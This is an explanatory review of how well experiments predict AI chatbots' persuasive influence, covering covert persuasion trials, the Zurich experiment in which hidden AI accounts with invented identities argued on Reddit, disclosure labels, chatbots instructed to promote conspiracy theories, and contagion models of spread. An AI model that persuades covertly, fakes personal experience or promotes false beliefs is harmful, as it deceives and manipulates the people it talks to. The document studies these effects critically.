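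Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to support a policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on each estimate would be roughly 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. The stealth effect could then be zero or a few times the estimate, but not plausibly close to 0.36.

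The average could be small because the policy rarely came up or because covert arguments are weak. If the policy came up for only one user in ten and the chatbot moved each of those users by 0.36, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be the same if the policy came up for everybody and covert arguments had a tenth of the force of open ones. If the policy rarely came up, the effect could be much larger for a subject that people constantly ask about, such as an election in its final week, but it would stay small if covert arguments are weak.

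Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for this way of using an assistant. A forecaster who applied the survey-style effect of 0.36 to every user would have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

However, the experiment covered only one policy and one custom-built chatbot, which raised the policy only when the conversation gave it an opening. Another chatbot might bring up the subject unprompted, at the risk of annoying people, or slant its answers on dozens of related questions. The reported effects also include only changes in users' own attitudes, not any influence on their friends and families. And the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate, because the eight weeks of conversations differed from the single conversation in style as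 well as number.

A small effect can still matter if enough people use the product. If half of all adults used such an assistant and their support shifted by an average of one percentage point, national support would change by half a point. That is more than ten times the effect of Chen's paid advertisement per person reached.

Shopping is a more favourable setting for hidden persuasion because someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already raised the subject the seller cares about. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that companies have a growing incentive to build commercial influence into such conversations. The eight-week result is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how AI affects purchases.

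### The secret experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, people seek out counterarguments by posting an opinion and inviting others to change it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there, and they reported the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*.

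The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from their posting history. The third version was trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 candidate replies, a judging model chose the best by knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

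| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18 per cent |
| Generic AI | 17 per cent |
| AI trained on past winners | 9 per cent |
| Human users | 3 per cent |

Nobody had paid these posters or recruited them for a study, so large effects of AI are not confined to paid survey respondents. Personalisation added almost nothing, as in the *Levers* experiments.

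The gap between AI and people is hard to interpret. The researchers had no control group of posts without an AI comment, so the 17 per cent figure isn't a treatment effect. Some posters who awarded the AI a delta might have changed their minds anyway after reading somebody else's comment. The human figure also covers every direct reply, including careless ones, whereas the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts and avoided posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers did check that the AI's speed didn't explain the gap.

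The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because users later deleted the rest. If the AI would have earned no deltas on the deleted posts, its overall success rate would fall to 6 or 7 per cent, still about double the human rate. So the AI probably did have an advantage, but its size is uncertain.

The choice of forum matters more for a forecast than any of this. Posters on r/ChangeMyView have volunteered to hear opposing views and are waiting for replies, so exposure and uptake are close to complete. The experiment measures how often such people change their minds, but not how many people would seek out such a discussion. Many other users saw the comments too, since the AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's tally of users' votes. Deltas don't measure how the comments affected the opinions of people who only read them.

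The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's users had not agreed to take part. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the posting had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint was no longer publicly available. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment as discontinued, but its timeline shows that data collection had already ended when the backlash stopped publication.

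The affair also shows why better field evidence is hard to get. A secret experiment is realistic because it reaches people who never volunteered, but it is objectionable for the same reason. Asking for consent brings back some of the selection that field experiments are supposed to remove.

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as having a particular profession or being an immigrant or a trauma survivor. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience that the AI could not have had, and 75 per cent cited outside sources. The AI disagreed with the poster to some degree in 93 per cent, often while conceding a point. It relied more on authority and was more combative than human commenters on the forum.

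The released comments aren't labeled with the version of the AI that wrote them, so they can't show which tactics won deltas or whether the false identities explain the AI's success. The Nicole experiment is some evidence against that explanation, since a chatbot posing as a teacher was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. But it tested only one fictional teacher on one issue, and an invented trauma might be more persuasive than an invented job.

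### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) tested whether such a notice protects anyone. They had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, in a conversation presented as campaign outreach. All participants got the same chatbot, which used the most effective persuasion prompt from the *Levers* experiments.

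The views of participants who saw no notice moved by 12.6 points out of 100. Those who saw a prominent AI label moved by 13.1 points, so the label did not reduce persuasion. It gave most people no new information, as 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their views moved by 6.3 points.

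These three figures are changes from before to after the conversation, with no control group that went without persuasion. If answering twice would by itself have moved people by two points, the chatbot's own effect fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, a cut of about 60 per cent. The difference between the groups is valid either way because people were randomly assigned to them. Disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues.

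This is close to the 48 per cent reduction that Orchinik and Rand got from a short general warning. But in the experiments on conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with about 11 without the notice. Given the uncertainty, the notice could have reduced the effect by a third, but probably not by half.

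The subject matter may explain the disagreement. Whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact, and good evidence is still good when it comes from someone with an agenda. In an argument over policy, a speaker can mislead with true facts by choosing only those that suit one side, so it helps to know that the speaker has a side. The wording also differed, and a notice that quotes an instruction to conceal the goal is more alarming than a statement that the AI will try to persuade.

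Researchers still don't know how disclosure affects people's willingness to start talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation, and Orchinik and Rand required three. Once free to stop, people who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had not, but outside a study they could have ignored the chatbot from the start.

They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for it, which suggests that some would have stayed away. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly object that most experiments in the field force exposure and leave out whether people regard the outreach as legitimate. If disclosure halved both the number of conversations and the effect of each, the total effect would fall to a quarter. A standard persuasion test would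 show it falling only to half, because everyone in the test has the conversation.

### How well survey experiments have matched the field

Researchers were comparing surveys with real life long before chatbots. Chen and colleagues draw on several of these comparisons, including Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments. It found that campaign contact has minimal effects on how Americans vote in general elections, although survey experiments routinely find that campaign messages persuade people.

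A 2010 paper by Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit compared survey experiments on immigration and on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, with real government announcements on the same topics. Giving people the information in a survey changed their attitudes, but the announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They had some effect on people who had come across the facts in the news, but it was smaller than in the surveys and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Both of Zaller's steps were weaker outside the survey, since fewer people received the message and those people accepted less of it.

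A forecaster who multiplies the effect found in a survey by the share of people who will see the message corrects for only the first loss. Chen's calculation for chatbots makes only this correction.

Laboratory results have matched field results more closely in order than in size. In 2015 Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reviewed social science experiments run in both settings and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. A rank correlation compares only the order of effects, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation, so treatments that did well in the laboratory tended to do well in the field. Coppock and Green warned that the figure might be distorted, because researchers choose which pairs to compare and which results to publish.

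The 0.73 figure may also not hold for ranking AI models, because the experiments in that review tested very different treatments, and large differences are hard to overturn. Two releases of the same chatbot may be only a point or two apart in a survey, so a modest difference in how many people reply to each could reverse their order. The Zurich experiment came close to testing this when it randomly assigned three versions of an AI in the field and found that one did half as well as the others. A survey test of the same three versions would show whether both methods rank them in the same order.

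## Epidemic-style models of how a message is passed on

Field experiments can count the people a chatbot reaches, but they rarely track what those people tell others. Researchers often study this spillover with models from epidemiology, in which a message passes from person to person like an infection. Persuasion tests rarely measure how readily people pass a message on, but in these models the same small increase in that readiness can either barely matter or multiply the message's reach tenfold.

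### The susceptible, infected, recovered model

The standard epidemic model divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible, who have not yet caught the disease, the infected, who can transmit it, and the recovered, who can neither transmit it nor catch it again. For a message, the infected are the people currently passing it on, and the recovered are those who have stopped. With *S* susceptible people, *I* infected and *Q* recovered, the equations are

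$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The fraction *S*/*N* reduces that number as the message spreads, because more contacts have already had it. Infected people stop spreading the message at a rate of γ per day, so each spreads it for 1/γ days on average.

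The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further people to whom one convinced person passes the message while almost everyone is still susceptible:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma} = \text{contacts per day} \times \text{chance of transmission} \times \text{days spent spreading}$$

Suppose someone mentions a claim to ten people a day for three days, and 3 per cent of those people start spreading it themselves. Then *R*, the average number of new spreaders each spreader produces, is 10 × 0.03 × 3, or 0.9. If *R* is below 1, each round of spreading is smaller than the one before and the message dies out, but if it is above 1, the message can grow until it runs short of new people.

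The model assumes simple contagion, in which every exposure has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover ideas that people accept only after hearing them from several others. It also assumes that everybody has about the same number of contacts. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, give the threshold for a random network in which the number of contacts varies:

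$$R_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\bar{k})^2}$$

The number of contacts per person has mean $\bar{k}$ and standard deviation σ. If σ equals $\bar{k}$, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. On a network like Twitter, where a few accounts have tens of millions of followers, it falls close to zero, because even a dull message may reach one of those accounts by chance.

### Rumours that people have already heard

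In the 1960s the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall proposed a variant for rumours. In their model, people stop spreading a rumour when they tell someone who already knows it, rather than after a certain time, presumably because people don't enjoy telling stale news. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, similarly suggest that a rumour may be less satisfying to spread once many people know it.

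In rumour models, spreaders stop when they meet people who already know the rumour. At first nobody else knows it, so nothing makes them stop, and the rumour can spread without passing a threshold. In the basic version, about 80 per cent of the population eventually hears the rumour, however often people meet. If spreaders also lose interest over time, there is a threshold again.

An automated account doesn't get bored and can keep posting after everyone has heard the message, so neither stopping rule suits it. Such accounts could increase a message's reach without being any more persuasive than a human.

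### Equal gains with unequal results

Suppose one person, the seed, starts a message with *R* below 1. The seed passes it to *R* people on average, they pass it to *R*² more, and so on. The average total, including the seed, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

Above 1 this sum has no limit, and the size of the population sets the ceiling instead. Let *f* be the share of people the message finally reaches. The average person then receives *Rf* successful transmissions over the whole outbreak. If these arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is $e^{-Rf}$, so

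$$f = 1 - e^{-Rf}$$

The table shows what happens when a message becomes 10 per cent more contagious.

| *R* before | Reach before | *R* after | Reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 people per seed | 0.55 | 2.2 people per seed |
| 0.9 | 10 people per seed | 0.99 | 100 people per seed |
| 1 | About 0 per cent of the population | 1.1 | 18 per cent |
| 2 | 80 per cent | 2.2 | 84 per cent |
| 3 | 94 per cent | 3.3 | 96 per cent |

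The percentages apply when an outbreak takes off. Even above the threshold, a message that starts with one person can die out by chance.

A forecaster therefore needs to know how contagious the message already was. A slight improvement matters most when *R* is close to 1, because a message that nobody repeats still won't spread, and one that everyone repeats has few people left to reach.

The multiplier can also reverse a ranking. Suppose message A convinces 12 of every 100 people who see it and has an *R* of 0.2, while message B convinces only 6 but has an *R* of 0.8. A persuasion test would put A well ahead. But once both messages stop spreading, A has convinced 12/(1 − 0.2), or 15 people, and B has convinced 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30.

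### Fitting the models to social media

Estimates of *R* for real topics vary greatly with the model. In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) collected 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about the coronavirus from five platforms between 1 January and 14 February 2020. They counted people as infected once they started posting about the subject. They then estimated *R* with both the standard epidemic model and a simpler growth curve that slows over time.

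| Platform | *R* from the growth curve | *R* from the epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42 to 1.52 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44 to 1.51 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56 to 1.70 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65 to 2.06 | 4.0 to 5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02 to 2.64 | 110 to 160 |

The two methods disagree by far more than their margins of error. In the equation for the final share, the lowest Twitter estimate means that 67 per cent of people eventually join in, and the highest means over 99 per cent. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the epidemic model's Instagram figure is absurd, because the number of people posting there jumped too abruptly for the model to fit. Yet both methods rank the platforms in nearly the same order, so these fits are better for comparing platforms than for predicting how far a topic will spread.

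News from questionable outlets spread in much the same pattern as news from reliable ones, but the reactions it drew varied by platform. On Gab, which has a largely far-right user base and little moderation, posts linking to questionable outlets drew about four times as many reactions as posts linking to reliable ones. On Twitter they drew about the same number, and on YouTube about a third as many. A laboratory therefore cannot measure a message's *R* once and apply it to every platform.

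Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built a model around the enormous differences in people's follower counts, which the standard model ignores. They fitted it to about 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misleading claims around the 2020 US election. The model runs in five-minute steps. Each post makes its topic more visible according to how many followers its author has, that visibility fades, and the visibility at each step determines the expected number of new posts in the next.

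The researchers then simulated measures against misinformation. Prompts that cut everybody's sharing by 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent reduced the total number of posts by 15, 26, 40 and 56 per cent. The formula 1/(1 − *R*) gives almost the same reductions if *R* is 0.78: 15, 26, 41 and 59 per cent. It also implies that if something made people 10 per cent more willing to share, the total would rise by 55 per cent.

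In the model, combining modest measures worked better than using any one of them. One package used a prompt to cut sharing by 10 per cent, slowed the spread of 5 per cent of topics after two hours, removed a fifth of those topics after four hours, and banned large or verified accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. It reduced posts by 53 per cent, and a stricter version by 63 per cent. These figures are predictions, because nobody has tested the packages on a real platform.

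Bak-Coleman and colleagues deliberately modelled resharing rather than belief. They argue that a follower can see a claim and repost it after a single person posts it, whereas changing a belief often takes more than one source. Halving the number of posts would therefore not necessarily halve the number of people who believe the claim.

### What a persuasion test can supply

In an epidemic model, the result of a persuasion test mostly helps determine the number of seeds, the people the chatbot convinces directly. *R* depends on what happens when those people talk to others without the chatbot. In the contest with human experts, AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as people do. Someone who repeats one half-remembered argument to a friend also lacks AI's advantage in speed and length.

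If one chatbot makes twice as many converts as another, and *R* is the same for both and below 1, its message will reach about twice as many people in total. The persuasion test then ranks the two correctly. The ranking can be wrong if one chatbot makes people more eager to talk about the subject, gives them arguments that are easier to remember, or writes something they can forward.

People also repeat claims they don't believe and keep quiet about claims they do believe, so a forecast needs separate figures for how many people hear a message second-hand and how far it moves them. In the invented campaign described earlier, a chatbot talks to 3 per cent of adults and moves them by 10 points, a direct effect of 0.3 points across the population before any fading. If hearing the argument from another person moves someone by 2 points, spillover adds 0.06 points when *R* is 0.5, 0.26 when *R*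 is 0.9 and 0.57 when *R* is 1.1, after allowing for people who hear it more than once. The persuasion test would give the same result in all three cases, although in the last one the full effect is nearly three times the direct effect.

### Belief and sharing in the conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both belief and willingness to share. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory.

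| Chatbot | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change when it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Apart from the version told to be accurate, the chatbots were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

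Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the share of false claims in its promotional arguments from 23 per cent to 6 per cent. The instruction also stopped the model from arguing for the theory in 15 per cent of conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept almost two thirds of its usual effect, because it could mislead people with selected true statements.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. The proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1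 with Gemini, and chance could explain each increase.

In a model of spread, an AI that debunks conspiracy theories has an advantage over one that promotes them, even if their effects on belief roughly cancel out. The debunker reduces the number of people passing the theory on, while many of the promoter's converts keep their new belief to themselves. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because being caught spreading something false would hurt their reputation.

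Changes in belief only weakly predicted changes in sharing. The correlation was 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking, so changes in belief accounted for 12 to 17 per cent of the variance in changes in sharing. Debunking kept its advantage on sharing even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's position. The petition experiments showed a similar gap between attitudes and action.

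The exact size of debunking's advantage is less certain. The researchers estimate that debunking changed sharing about three times as much as promotion did when the chatbots followed their instructions. But the experiment had no group that chatted about something neutral. The researchers left it out because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among such people. That finding doesn't show whether people write a more cautious post the second time they are asked. If that alone lowered support in the posts by about 8 points, the true effects of promotion and debunking would be roughly equal. Nothing in the results suggests a drop that large, but only a neutral group could rule it out. The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers didn't want to put conspiracy theories online.

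The false beliefs the chatbots created were easy to reverse within the experiment. When a second chatbot corrected the claims made by the GPT-4o model without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. Everyone received that correction immediately, but on social media a correction usually arrives later and reaches only some of the people who saw the claim. By then, others may have passed the claim on.

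### Most online content does not travel in long chains

This arithmetic matters less if people rarely pass things on. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how seven kinds of online content and services spread, including news links on Twitter, a puzzle game and a paid phone service. The average chain contained only 1.1 to 1.4 people, including the person who started it. Between 94 and 99 per cent of adopters either started a chain or were one step away from someone who did.

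Those averages correspond to an *R* of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 under the formula 1/(1 − *R*). When *R* is 0.2, making a message 10 per cent more contagious increases its total reach by less than 3 per cent. If most AI-written political content behaves like this, sharing adds little to its direct effect, and the number of people it reaches directly matters more to a forecast.

Rare successes might still follow a different pattern, so Goel and colleagues looked for them in the 2016 study among about a billion chains on Twitter. Only one in 4,000 reached 100 people. For each of these, they calculated the average number of steps between any two people in the chain. This average is about 2 when everybody gets a message from the same account, and higher when the message passes from person to person. Even among pictures and videos shared at least 10,000 times, the typical value was below 3. The correlation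 between a chain's size and its average number of steps was between 0 and 0.2. Content that "went viral" had mostly come from someone with a huge audience.

The standard epidemic model can partly reproduce this. On a simulated network with very uneven follower counts, an *R* of about 0.5 gave roughly the right number of large chains and the right weak relationship between size and steps. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommendation systems, later reproduced that weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.09. But the model could not reproduce the variety in the real data, where chains of the same size ranged from pure broadcasts to long branching trees.

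A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users reaches them all directly, so *R* is a secondary concern if the chatbot's owner wants to use it to influence public opinion.

Chains of sharing may still matter, for two reasons. First, petitions typically went through three or four rounds of sharing, noticeably more than pictures or videos. AI also raised petition signing in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so for petitions, direct persuasion and onward sharing may reinforce each other. Second, Twitter data from 2011 and 2012 leave out conversations at home or at work, where a person might repeat a chatbot's argument that they never post.

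### What a growth curve cannot show

An advertising campaign or a news story can produce the same rising curve of posts or adopters as an epidemic. In Goel and colleagues' sample of Twitter chains, the one closest to a pure broadcast and the one passed along through the most people had almost identical growth curves. A forecaster who fitted an epidemic model to both would get a similar *R* for each, even though almost nobody in the broadcast had passed the message on.

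Posting about the coronavirus changed on all five platforms studied around 20 January 2020, when the World Health Organization issued its first situation report. Many people probably began posting because of the news rather than another user's post, but the epidemic model behind the estimates counts them all as infected by other users. *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) found several peaks in online activity about the virus, but the standard model produces only one.

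Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested their model more strictly by starting it with the first few minutes of each burst and simulating the rest. The simulations produced 10.8 million posts in total, close to the 10.4 million in the data. But they also used the real follower counts of the people who posted at each later step, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The researchers had also excluded 90 of their 544 candidate bursts, mostly because the model fitted them badly. The excluded bursts included the claims about Dominion voting machines, and the researchers say the model would probably fail for any story with heavy news coverage.

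Fitting the curve more closely would not solve this, because the curve doesn't show who heard the message from whom. Researchers have to trace those links directly, or run an experiment in which they decide who is exposed to whom.

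## Complex contagion theory and the need for several sources

In the epidemic models above, every exposure has the same chance of success, so the fifth friend to mention a message is no more convincing than the first. But many people will join a protest only once others have, or believe a strange story only after a second person tells it. When people wait for each other like this, the average effect of a message on individuals can be a poor guide to what a group will do.

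### One person in a crowd of a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has an adoption threshold, here the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

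If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Suppose a chatbot lowers the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people in this second crowd by 10 each. The average threshold falls by 5, but there is still only one rioter. Another chatbot lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, which reduces the average by only 0.01 but leads everybody to riot. A test that ranked the chatbots by their average effect on thresholds would put the first one ahead, even though only the second increased the number of rioters.

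In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd. If a share $r_t$ is taking part at one moment, the share at the next is

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

Growth stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*, and that point depends on the whole spread of thresholds. In Granovetter's riot model, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots when it is just above.

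This extreme sensitivity arises partly because the people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) had people act against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. At Granovetter's critical point, when people followed their thresholds exactly, participation spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the crowds of 100 and stalled in the rest. With the randomness added, it spread to nearly everyone in all of these crowds within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap. Crowds of 1,000 took only ten rounds, but groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

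A whole country is therefore probably less fragile than Granovetter's square. But people deciding whether to take a political stand mostly watch their own friends and colleagues, and a circle of a dozen is closer in size to the group of ten than to the crowd of 1,000.

### Why a second source can matter

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, applied the idea of adoption thresholds, earlier used to study crowds, to social networks. They call a contagion complex if a person must have contact with at least two adopters before adopting. The requirement is about the number of sources, not the number of exposures. A cold is not complex in this sense, because although it may take ten meetings to pass on, all ten can be with the same person. If a contagion is complex, a tenth appeal from one friend can't substitute for a first appeal from another.

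Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. Some actions, such as going on strike, are safer or more useful when others take part. Some claims need confirmation, because a surprising story seems less likely to be invented when different people tell it. Some choices need legitimacy, as when people dress in a new style only after their friends do. Finally, excitement and anger build when people gather.

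Simple contagions benefit from long ties, which carry news or disease quickly to distant parts of the network. Centola and Macy argue that complex contagions often need clustered networks, in which people's contacts know one another and can reinforce the same message. For example, suppose people stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, and each adopts a behaviour once two contacts have. If two neighbours adopt, the next person along knows both of them and adopts too. The person after that knows the new adopter and the nearer of the original two, so they also adopt, and the behaviour spreads all the way round.

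If one of those links is moved to a stranger on the far side of the ring, a disease can spread across this long tie, but a complex contagion cannot, because the stranger knows only one adopter. Removing the link from its original place may also stop the contagion from spreading locally. If people need two sources, a shortcut between the two neighbourhoods needs three links, two to convince the first person and one more to help that person convince the next. If people need three sources, it needs six links.

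Centola and Macy simulated networks of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. A moderate number of long ties helped spread a behaviour that needed two sources, but it stopped spreading once they had randomly rewired more than about 10 per cent of links. For a behaviour that needed three sources, the limit was about 3 per cent. In every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99 per cent of people or less than 1 per cent.

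Centola and Macy also tried giving some people enough influence to convert all their contacts unaided, as an extremely persuasive AI might. This didn't remove the need for clustering, because the converts were ordinary people whose friends still needed to hear from someone else. The test was demanding, because they made everyone else less influential to keep the average constant, which an AI wouldn't do. They also note that if there are enough highly influential sources to reach everyone directly, the contagion is effectively a simple one. A chatbot that most adults use could come close to this if people accept it as a source.

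### How several friends can reverse a ranking

Real people are rarely as strict as a fixed threshold implies. In the model by Wan and colleagues, a person may adopt after hearing from just one adopter, but social reinforcement makes adoption more likely once they have heard from enough different adopters. Each exposure succeeds with probability $p_1$ while the person has encountered fewer than *i* different adopters, and with probability $p_2$ from the *i*-th adopter onwards.

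If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal, the contagion is simple. If $p_2$ is larger, it is complex.

If *i* = 2, reinforcement begins with the second friend. After three different friends have each passed on the message once, the probability that a person has adopted is $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)^2$. The table compares three invented messages.

| Message | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Adopted after one friend | After two friends | After three friends |
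|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 27 per cent |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2 per cent | 41 per cent | 65 per cent |
| C | 0.08 | 0.16 | 8 per cent | 23 per cent | 35 per cent |

A persuasion test exposes each participant to one source, so at best it measures $p_1$. A would appear five times as effective as B, although B is more than twice as effective among people who hear from three friends. Repeating the test on the same participants wouldn't reveal B's advantage, because ten exposures from one source would convince 65 per cent of people for A and only 18 per cent for B.

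Message B is an extreme case, because its second source is 20 times as persuasive as its first. Wan and colleagues point out that in studies of real behaviour, reinforcement rarely more than doubles the rate of adoption. Message C stays within that limit and still overtakes A. But if reinforcement can at most double a message's chances, a rival must start at about 6 per cent to match A by the third friend, and one that starts at 5 per cent or less never catches up. A message with a fivefold lead in a persuasion test would therefore probably stay ahead, but one that leads by 10 to 8 could be overtaken. Many of the differences between leading chatbots are closer to 10 to 8 than to fivefold.

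### The dispute over long ties

Researchers disagree about which networks spread complex contagions best. In Centola and Macy's main model, people never adopt after contact with only one adopter. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) occasionally allowed such adoption in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, and found that long ties then speed up the spread.

In their model, the behaviour first spreads from neighbour to neighbour through these rare adoptions. Once a long enough stretch of people has adopted, two of its long ties are likely to lead to the same distant person. That person now has two sources, so they adopt and can start a new patch. In one simulated network of 1,000 people, the behaviour spread faster with long ties than with only short ones once the chance of adopting from a single source exceeded 0.74 per cent per round. The required chance falls as the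 network grows.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on hundreds of real social networks, including those of Chinese farming villages and US college students on Facebook. They assumed that two adopting contacts always convinced a person and that one had a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the links made the behaviour spread faster on average in all five collections of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 per cent more links at random made it spread faster than adding 25 per cent more between people who already shared contacts.

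Centola and Macy had also tried random adoption and still found that long ties slowed complex contagions. Eckles and colleagues attribute the difference in results to what happens after someone adopts. Centola and Macy had people reconsider every round, so those who had adopted because of one contact tended to switch back soon. Eckles and colleagues assume that adoption mostly lasts, which is reasonable for a purchase or a signature but less so for an opinion acquired from a chatbot, since around 60 per cent of the effect in the *Levers* experiments had disappeared after a month. Clustered friends may matter more for maintaining such an opinion than for spreading a product.

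Wan and colleagues explain much of the disagreement as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. Suppose two friends start a message in a network where everyone has six contacts. If links are random, the friends have five other contacts each, almost certainly with no overlap, so ten people hear the message from one source. In a clustered ring, they reach only six people, but four of them hear it from both friends. In the first round, message A would convince about one person on average in either network. Message B would convince an average of 0.2 people in the random network and 1.7 in the clustered one.

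Clustering usually gave no such advantage across the combinations of $p_1$ and $p_2$ that Wan and colleagues simulated. Even in the most favourable conditions, the clustered network spread the behaviour to at least 5 per cent more of the population in only 22 per cent of combinations. The share for real messages could differ, because they may fall mostly in one part of the simulated range. Still, clustering gained a 5 per cent lead only when reinforcement nearly doubled the chance of adoption, so it probably helps less often than Centola and Macy's original model suggests.

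Much depends on how long people go on talking about what they have adopted. In a random network where each person has *k* contacts and stays influential for *T* rounds, Wan and colleagues calculate that a message takes off if $p_1$ is at least

$$p_1^* = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k-1}\right)^{1/T}$$

With 12 contacts and one round of influence, this is 9.1 per cent, so A would take off and B would die out. With ten rounds, it falls to just under 1 per cent, and B would take off as well. A forecaster would therefore want to know whether people mention a chatbot's argument once or keep returning to it for weeks, which persuasion tests don't record.

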